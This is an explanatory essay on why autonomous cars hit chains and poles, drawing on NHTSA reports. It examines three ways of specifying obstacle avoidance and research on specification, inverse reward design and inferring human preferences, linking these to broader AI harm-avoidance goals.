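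It is also hard to tell how much Waymo's update for chains and gates helped. NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume* says the fleet drove about two million miles a week in 2025. At that pace, Waymo's cars would have driven about 52 million miles between April and September. They had five known chain collisions in that period, or about one every 10 million miles. This fits Waymo's claim of an improvement, but the 2024 figure includes gates and the 2025 one doesn't. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of many minor collisions on 16 June 2025. Companies may also miss some of these collisions at first. Waymo learned only on 26 June 2025 that its car had damaged the chain in Phoenix in April.

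Tesla's record is too short for much of a comparison. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, counts 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's figure for ordinary drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. Tesla was then still withholding its descriptions of the crashes. Electrek reports that the descriptions, released in May 2026, showed that other drivers had caused most of the crashes.

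Only one of those 14 crashes involved a chain. With one event in 800,000 miles, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate runs from one every 32 million miles to one every 140,000. Waymo's rates fall well inside that range, so these collisions can't show whether camera-only cars hit more chains than cars with lidar. Most of Tesla's miles also had a safety monitor in the car, who might have prevented other collisions. By the summer of 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had driven only about 380,000 miles without a safety monitor, compared with Waymo's 220 million, according to TechRadar.

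Even counting collisions with chains requires reading the written descriptions. Waymo's report on the Phoenix collision lists the object as "Other, see Narrative", and its report on the Austin collision lists a similar chain as "Other Fixed Object". While Tesla withheld its descriptions, outsiders could not know that its car in Austin had hit a chain.

The public reports on the collisions with chains list speed, weather and the car's movement, but not what the perception system had detected before the impact. Those collisions injured no one. For the fatal Uber crash in 2018, investigators published a second-by-second account of what the system had detected.

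## What "avoid anything solid" leaves unsaid

Even a second-by-second account of what a car detected can't show whether its software did the right thing unless someone has stated what the right thing was. A specification states what a system must do, precisely enough to train or test against. "Avoid anything solid" is inadequate as a specification because people expect drivers to go over roads and speed bumps, which are solid, and to stop for floodwater, which isn't. A specification has to settle such cases in advance.

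### Three ways to write the goal

The simplest precise version is to keep clear of every object on a list. If object $i$ belongs to category $c_i$ and is $d_i$ metres from the car, $K$ is the list and $\Delta$ is a safety margin, then the car must keep

$$d_i > \Delta \quad \text{for every } i \text{ with } c_i \in K$$

An occupancy grid suggests a version without categories. If $V$ is the set of cells that the car will pass through and $F$ is the set of cells that contain something, the two sets must not overlap:

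$$V \cap F = \varnothing$$

The third version is to minimise expected harm. As in the Phoenix pole example, the planner chooses the path with the lowest total $C = \sum_i P_i D_i + B$, where $P_i$ and $D_i$ are the probability and damage of each collision, and $B$ covers delay and other drawbacks.

These goals lead to different behaviour even with perfect perception. The table assumes software that identifies every object, detects exactly which cells are full and estimates physical damage correctly. The list contains people, animals, vehicles, buildings, walls, fences, poles and plants.

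| Case | What people want | Listed objects | Occupied cells | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel chain across an entrance | Stop | Drives in | Stops | Stops |
| Closed glass door | Stop | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Plastic bag on the road | Drive on | Drives on | Stops | Drives on |
| Tall grass on a farm track | Drive on slowly | Stops | Stops | Drives on slowly |
| Flexible posts closing a lane | Keep out | Keeps out | Keeps out | Drives through |
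| Deep floodwater | Stop | Drives in | Unclear | Stops |
| Gap between cones closing a lane | Keep out | Drives through | Drives through | Drives through |

A longer list of categories would cover the chain, but categories don't reliably show what a car can drive through. "Plants" includes both grass and tree trunks. A chain blocks a car when it hangs at knee height but not when it lies flat on the ground.

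The occupied-cell version handles the chain well but also stops for the bag and the grass. Floodwater fills cells without being solid. If water counts as occupying a cell, the car stops for every puddle, and if it doesn't, the car drives into a flood. Whether the car should stop depends on how deep the water is compared with the car.

Expected harm gives the right answer in five of the seven cases. It fails on the posts, which bend, and on the gap between the cones, where there is nothing to hit. It would also fail on the plastic chains used in many car parks, because driving through one does little more than scratch the paint.

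### A pole that the car detects and hits

The expected-harm version can also go wrong on a solid object that perception has located perfectly. Waymo's collision with a utility pole in Phoenix involved a low damage score, but NHTSA's recall report lists the cause as "not reported", so the reason for the low score is unknown. One possibility is that the software uses a single average for everything that looks like a post.

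Suppose that of every 100 posts, 95 are flexible and do 1 unit of damage to a car that hits them, and 5 are rigid and do 60. The average damage is

$$D = \frac{95 \times 1 + 5 \times 60}{100} = 3.95$$

A car can pull over where a post stands or stop in the middle of the alley. Its perception system gives the post a probability of 1, so pulling over has an expected penalty of $1 \times 3.95 = 3.95$. Stopping in the alley has a penalty of 5 for blocking the way. The car therefore pulls over and hits the post, which turns out to be rigid.

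The arithmetic is correct. Over 100 such posts, hitting them all costs 395 and stopping every time costs 500. But software that could tell rigid posts from flexible ones would hit only the flexible ones and stop for the rigid ones, at a cost of $95 \times 1 + 5 \times 5 = 120$. The software can already locate a post and identify it as one, but it lacks information about what happens to a car that drives into it.

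### Passage and permission

That missing fact is an affordance, Gibson's term for what an object lets a particular body do. Whether a vehicle can get past the grass, the flood or the steel chain is also an affordance. A lorry can cross water that would float a small car, and a cyclist can ride round a chain that stops both. The answer depends on solidity, but also on height, depth, stiffness and the vehicle.

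The posts, the cones and the plastic chain need a different explanation, because a car could get past all of them. They work as messages to drivers, so contact is the wrong thing to measure. Customers are supposed to drive through the heavy strips hanging across a car wash entrance, while police tape closes a whole street even though it weighs almost nothing.

These messages also depend on who is driving and what else is happening. A road crew's truck may enter the coned-off lane, and other drivers may too if a police officer waves them through, even though the cones are the same in each case. The unstated goal therefore seems to concern affordances and social meaning as well as solidity.

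Supporters of the expected-harm version can reply that the table defines harm too narrowly. Driving into a closed lane endangers workers who may be out of sight, and it weakens a convention that protects everyone. If the table included those harms, the car would stay out of the lane. Decision theory gives this reply some support. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if someone's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, numbers can be assigned to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. So if people's wishes about chains, posts and cones meet those conditions, some harm estimate reproduces them.

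But the theorem starts from the preferences and gives no way to find the numbers without them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) mathematically models a designer whose true preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so the software optimises an approximation. The paper also studies scores that depend only on outcomes, not on how they came about. If a car drives through an empty closed lane and touches nothing, the outcome is the same as if it had waited, except that it arrives sooner. To rule this out, the score must count entering the lane as a harm in itself, which amounts to a rule about cones.

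The reply is correct but doesn't make the problem much easier. A good enough harm estimate would capture everything people mean, but building one requires working out what they mean. Estimating harm is still the best of the three versions to start from, since it at least lets the car treat a bag and a bollard differently.

### Can anyone specify what a car should see?

Another approach is to write a specification for perception alone and leave the decision to the planner. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) doubt that anyone can write one for software that distinguishes people from other objects. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues call writing one "very hard, if not impossible" for any task that imitates human perception.

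*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) shows why it is hard to define a pedestrian in code. A programmer could define one as something with a head, a torso, arms and legs, but to check an image against that definition, the software needs a definition of each body part in terms of pixels, and those are just as hard to write. Defining a chain as "metal links hanging between two posts" has the same problem.

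Seshia and his co-authors propose specifying the whole car instead. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* they write the goal of an emergency braking system as

$$\mathbf{G}\,[\,\text{car is moving} \Rightarrow \text{dist}(x_{\text{car}}, x_{\text{env}}) > \Delta\,]$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times" and $x_{\text{env}}$ is the position of an object in the environment. The 2016 paper calls a property like this straightforward to specify. It is straightforward to write, and it is useful for testing in a simulator, where the software knows the position of everything. But the formula says nothing about whether a plastic bag or a clump of grass counts as an object. A fixed margin causes trouble too. With $\Delta$ at 50 cm, a car could never park in a space that leaves 40 cm on either side.

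*CAMUS* (2019) proposes using a simulator to supply the missing definitions. To check that a car avoided every pedestrian in a photograph, a tester has to know where the pedestrians are, and software that could always find them would already have solved the problem. In a simulator, whoever builds the scene places the pedestrians, so their positions are known. The same would work for chains, but only if someone thought to include them.

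Researchers who try to prove things about networks usually settle for much less. A typical property says that if $x$ is a training image and $x'$ differs from it by no more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, the network must give both the same answer:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that verification uses small regions around the training images in place of the set of all realistic images, which nobody can define. If no training image shows a chain across an entrance, a proof about those regions doesn't cover that case. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) suggests using a second trained network as the specification, perhaps supplied by a regulator. This could catch many errors, but if both networks learned from data with the same gap, both would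 classify the entrance as clear.

### If a person can see it

People can see that an entrance is blocked without being able to define "blocked", so a specification could refer directly to people's judgement. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect a network's.

To make this testable, they first measure how much an image has changed. Their measure, $\Delta_v$, is 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the picture. Otherwise it is

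$$\Delta_v = 1 - \text{VIF}$$

where VIF, visual information fidelity, is a standard estimate of how much of the original's visual information survives. They then find the largest change that people tolerate. About 2,000 people, recruited online, saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose "car" or "not car". The pictures included originals and copies with one of eight changes, such as frost, blur or noise. For each kind of change, Hu and colleagues looked for the value $t$ of $\Delta_v$ at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. It was 0.98 for blur, 0.84 for frost and only 0.48 for shifted colours.

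A network meets the main requirement if its accuracy $m_t$ on images changed by up to $t$ is at least as high as its accuracy $m_0$ on the originals:

$$m_t \ge m_0$$

A second requirement compares the network's answers before and after the change, so it needs no correct labels. None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence.

That result is less damning than it sounds. ResNet-50 got 99.53% of the originals right and 99.08% of the noisy copies, a shortfall of 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass, it needed

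$$0.45 + 1.645 \times 0.61 \le 0$$

and the left side is 1.45. But the second term alone is 1.00, so with that margin of error a network that lost no accuracy at all would fail too. The evidence of a real gap is better for networks that classified smaller, blurrier images, where changes in contrast lowered accuracy by up to 8 points.

A more basic limitation for chains is that the requirement only compares a network with itself. A network that misses every chain in clear photographs would pass, because it can't do any worse in frosty ones. In a test closer to the paper's title, people would see photographs of entrances for a fifth of a second and say whether a car could and should drive in. The network would have to answer "no" wherever almost everyone did. People would take account of posts, cones and plastic chains without anyone having to define them.

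Hu and colleagues left tests of object detection to future work. "Whatever a person can see" is a reasonable minimum, but engineers shouldn't treat it as the limit. People walk into glass doors and fly aircraft into wires, and a car with lidar or ultrasound could do better.

### What the safety standard requires

Carmakers already work with ISO 21448, published as ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), which covers hazards that remain when every part works as designed. The older ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed sensor or a programming error. Examples in ISO 21448 include a car's inability to perceive its surroundings correctly and "divergent human expectations" about its decisions, and the standard says these matter particularly for machine learning.

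The standard divides the causes into insufficiencies of specification, where nobody stated the right behaviour, and insufficiencies of performance, where the system did not achieve it. Engineers must also look for triggering conditions, the specific circumstances that set off hazardous behaviour, and estimate the risk from scenarios that nobody has thought of yet.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle. The car can't predict what the pedestrian will do, because nobody specified that hidden areas may contain pedestrians. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. From this, the paper derives a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas.

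The same scheme applies to a chain. The car doesn't stop at a closed entrance because nobody specified that something may hang across it, so the training data must include labelled chains. The scheme is useful after a crash for working out what to change in the data. Using it before a crash is much harder, because someone has to think of the chain first. The standard organises the search for such cases but can't guarantee that it succeeds. ISO now lists the standard as due for revision.

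A company can also limit where its cars drive. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) says that a newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, considers AI systems that meet their safety requirements for only some of their possible inputs. A robotaxi company could use this approach to keep its cars out of private car parks until they reliably stop for chains.

### Learning goals that nobody wrote down

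If people can't write the whole goal, software might infer the rest. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) begins with a designer who writes a reward function, a formula that scores a robot's behaviour. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, but doesn't account for lava because there is none where the robot is tested. When the robot later encounters lava, its reward function has no penalty for crossing it.

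A robot that takes the formula literally may drive straight in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the formula as evidence of what the designer wants, on the assumption that designers tend to choose formulas that work well in the places they have in mind. If $\tilde w$ is the set of weights that the designer wrote and $w^*$ the set that would express the designer's real wishes, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right)$$

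Here $\tilde\phi$ describes the behaviour that the written weights produce in the training environment, such as the number of steps on dirt and on grass, and $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at choosing those weights. The number of steps on lava is zero, so whatever weight $w^*$ gives to lava is multiplied by zero. The written formula therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the software's uncertainty about it is unchanged.

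The robot then plans cautiously, judging each path by its worst plausible value. In a made-up example, a short path crosses lava and a long path avoids it. The short path is worth 10 if lava is harmless and −90 if it is harmful, while the long path is worth 6 either way. If the robot thinks there is a 1% chance that lava is harmful, the short path has the higher average value, at 9. But the cautious robot compares −90 with 6 and takes the long path.

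In the experiments, a simulated robot moved over a grid of squares. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that used the inferred uncertainty entered lava much less often than those that followed the formula literally. This was also true in a harder version, where the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers about each square.

Every method did worse when the software classified each square as dirt, grass or target before scoring it, because it classified some lava squares as "target". A car's perception system with a closed set of categories makes the same kind of error when it labels a ladder "road". Even a cautious planner then has no reason to avoid the ladder.

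The method also leads a robot to avoid unfamiliar things that are good or harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold, and a car built the same way might stop for every unfamiliar leaf. They suggest that the robot ask its designer when in doubt, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this into a series of questions. A robotaxi could put such questions to a remote operator, as long as it recognises when it is in doubt.

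### What an unbroken vase reveals

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, use a different source of evidence, the state in which people have left their surroundings. Suppose a person has been living in a room with an intact vase in the middle. They have crossed the room ten times, and half of the shortest routes go through the vase. If they didn't care about vases, the probability that it would still be unbroken is only $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. So a robot can infer that the person does care, even if its only instruction is to go to the door.

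In general, the software considers the possible pasts that could have led to the current state $s_0$, and looks for the preferences $\theta$ that make that state most likely:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{\text{pasts}} P(\text{past}, s_0 \mid \theta)$$

It then adds these preferences to the instruction. Shah and colleagues compared their method with a robot that follows the instruction literally, one that also avoids changing anything, and one that avoids making any situation harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

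| Test | Literal | Avoids changes | Keeps options open | Infers preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the person's usual route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs a new battery, not mentioned in the instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
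| Vase far from the person's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that avoids changes breaks the toy train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. The new method fails on the last test because the person never went near that vase, so the method can't infer anything from the vase being intact. Oddly, it succeeds if it isn't given the person's starting point, since it then takes into account routes that would have broken the vase.

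A street contains this kind of evidence too. Wheel ruts through tall grass show that people drive there. An intact chain across an entrance on a busy road suggests that drivers have been turning away from it. But a chain that someone put up an hour ago provides very little evidence, and so does a barrier on a road that nobody uses.

These were small grid worlds, and Shah and colleagues gave the software a description of how everything in them worked and a list of relevant features, including the number of broken vases. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced much of this with learned networks and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of the robot performing it. A real street is still far more complicated. And like inverse reward design, the method can only use the features that perception supplies. If the chain isn't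 one of them, the method can't use the fact that it is intact as evidence.

### Asking a language model

Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so some researchers now use them to fill in what an instruction leaves out. Lukas Brunke and colleagues (2025) used one to list unsafe combinations of objects for a robot arm, such as a cup of water held above a laptop, and turned each into a limit on where the arm could move. Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built ASIMOV, a test based partly on hospital injury reports, to measure whether models can tell desirable robot behaviour from undesirable. The best result, 84.3% agreement with people, relied on written rules that software had generated and revised.

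This approach suits the cones and the flexible posts, since people have written plenty about what those mean. It may suit chains less well. Rosenberg and colleagues found that vision-language models did worse on affordances than on most other questions, probably because people rarely write down what everyone can see. A model also has to detect an object before it can interpret it. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (2026) examines how well such models detect objects under the kind of difficult conditions that ISO 21448 covers. An 84.3% agreement rate would be far too low for a car's only safeguard, but a model with that rate could still be useful for flagging places where the car should slow down and check.

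### Was the goal wrong, or the eyesight?

When a car hits a chain, one view is that the goal was clear, since everyone at the company wanted the car to stop, but the sensors or the network weren't good enough. AI researchers would call this a capability failure. On this view, the remedy is better sensors, finer resolution and larger networks.

On the other view, the company's wishes are irrelevant, because the network was trained using only labelled images and a loss. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls the practice of letting data define correct behaviour "data-as-specification", and criticises it. If annotators marked the chain's pixels as road, ignoring the chain is a specification failure, because the network is doing what it was trained to do and a more capable one would ignore the chain more reliably.

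Scoring can contain the same mistake. In the lidar tests in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, a detection counts as wrong unless it matches a car that annotators marked. According to the paper, one of these "wrong" detections may have covered a real object that wasn't marked.

Three checks, done in order, could tell the two kinds of failure apart:

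1. Show people the camera images or lidar points recorded before the crash. If they can't find the chain either, the sensors are the likely problem.
2. Apply the labelling rules from training to those images, and calculate the loss for a network that reports the chain and for one that ignores it. If ignoring the chain gives the lower loss, the training goal was wrong.
3. Retrain the same network with chains labelled as obstacles. Separately, train a more capable network with the original labels. Then compare how many chains each one misses at the same rate of false alarms.

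The second check can be done on paper. In the earlier example, a chain covers 2,000 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 image. If the chain is labeled "obstacle", missing it almost completely adds about 0.0044 to the loss. If it is labeled "road", the network's loss rises by the same amount when it assigns a 99% probability to "obstacle" for those pixels.

The third check needs a control, because training on new photographs of chains gives the network practice with chains as well as a new goal. Two copies of the network should therefore train on the same new photographs, one with the chains labelled "road" and the other with them labelled "obstacle", so that any difference between the copies must come from the labels.

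Some failures don't fit either view neatly. If the training data contained no chains, the loss neither rewarded nor punished detecting them, as with the lava. If the data contained correctly labeled chains, but they made up only 0.01% of the pixels, the goal was right but had almost no influence on what the model learned.

Existing results suggest that the main problem differs by obstacle. For glass, much of it seems to be the training goal. Some training sets record the distance to whatever is behind a pane, and the depth network Metric3D V2 improved greatly after further training on simulated scenes with glass. For thin wires, capability seems to matter more. Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk's drone system still missed many wire pixels after training on labelled wires that were given extra weight.

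The Phoenix pole may involve both kinds of failure. According to NHTSA's report, Waymo updated its map so that it met the company's own specifications near poles. Waymo had already put that part of the goal in writing, and the map apparently fell short of it. The low damage score could have been a wrong goal or a poor estimate, depending on what Waymo had told its software about poles, which isn't public. The same is true of the chains. Anyone with the recordings and the labelling rules could do the first two checks in an afternoon, but only the companies have that material.

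### From chains to "do no harm"

People who want AI systems to avoid harm in general have tried the same three approaches. They can list forbidden actions, but the list will leave something out. They can penalise every change to the world, much as an occupancy grid treats every full cell as an obstacle. The system will then avoid changes people want, or break a toy train to stop it moving. Or they can have the system estimate harm and minimise it, but the result then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

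Gaps in training data also affect what a system can learn about people's wishes, because people reveal those wishes mainly where they have been at risk. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. Everyone wants it to stay there, but people did nothing to put it there, so software that studied the effects of their actions would not learn that they want it. A more powerful system could affect many more things that nobody has ever needed to protect.

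Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Nearly all drivers agree on whether a chain blocks an entrance, but people sincerely disagree about what counts as harm, and a surgeon has to cause some harm to prevent more. A car at 5 mph also has a safe default, which is to stop, whereas a doctor who does nothing may let a patient die.

Errors are also easier to find in driving than in medicine or economic policy. Anyone can quickly check whether an entrance was blocked, so each missed chain can become a correctly labelled example for the next round of training. The harm from a bad medical study or economic policy may take years to appear, and even then people may disagree about its cause.
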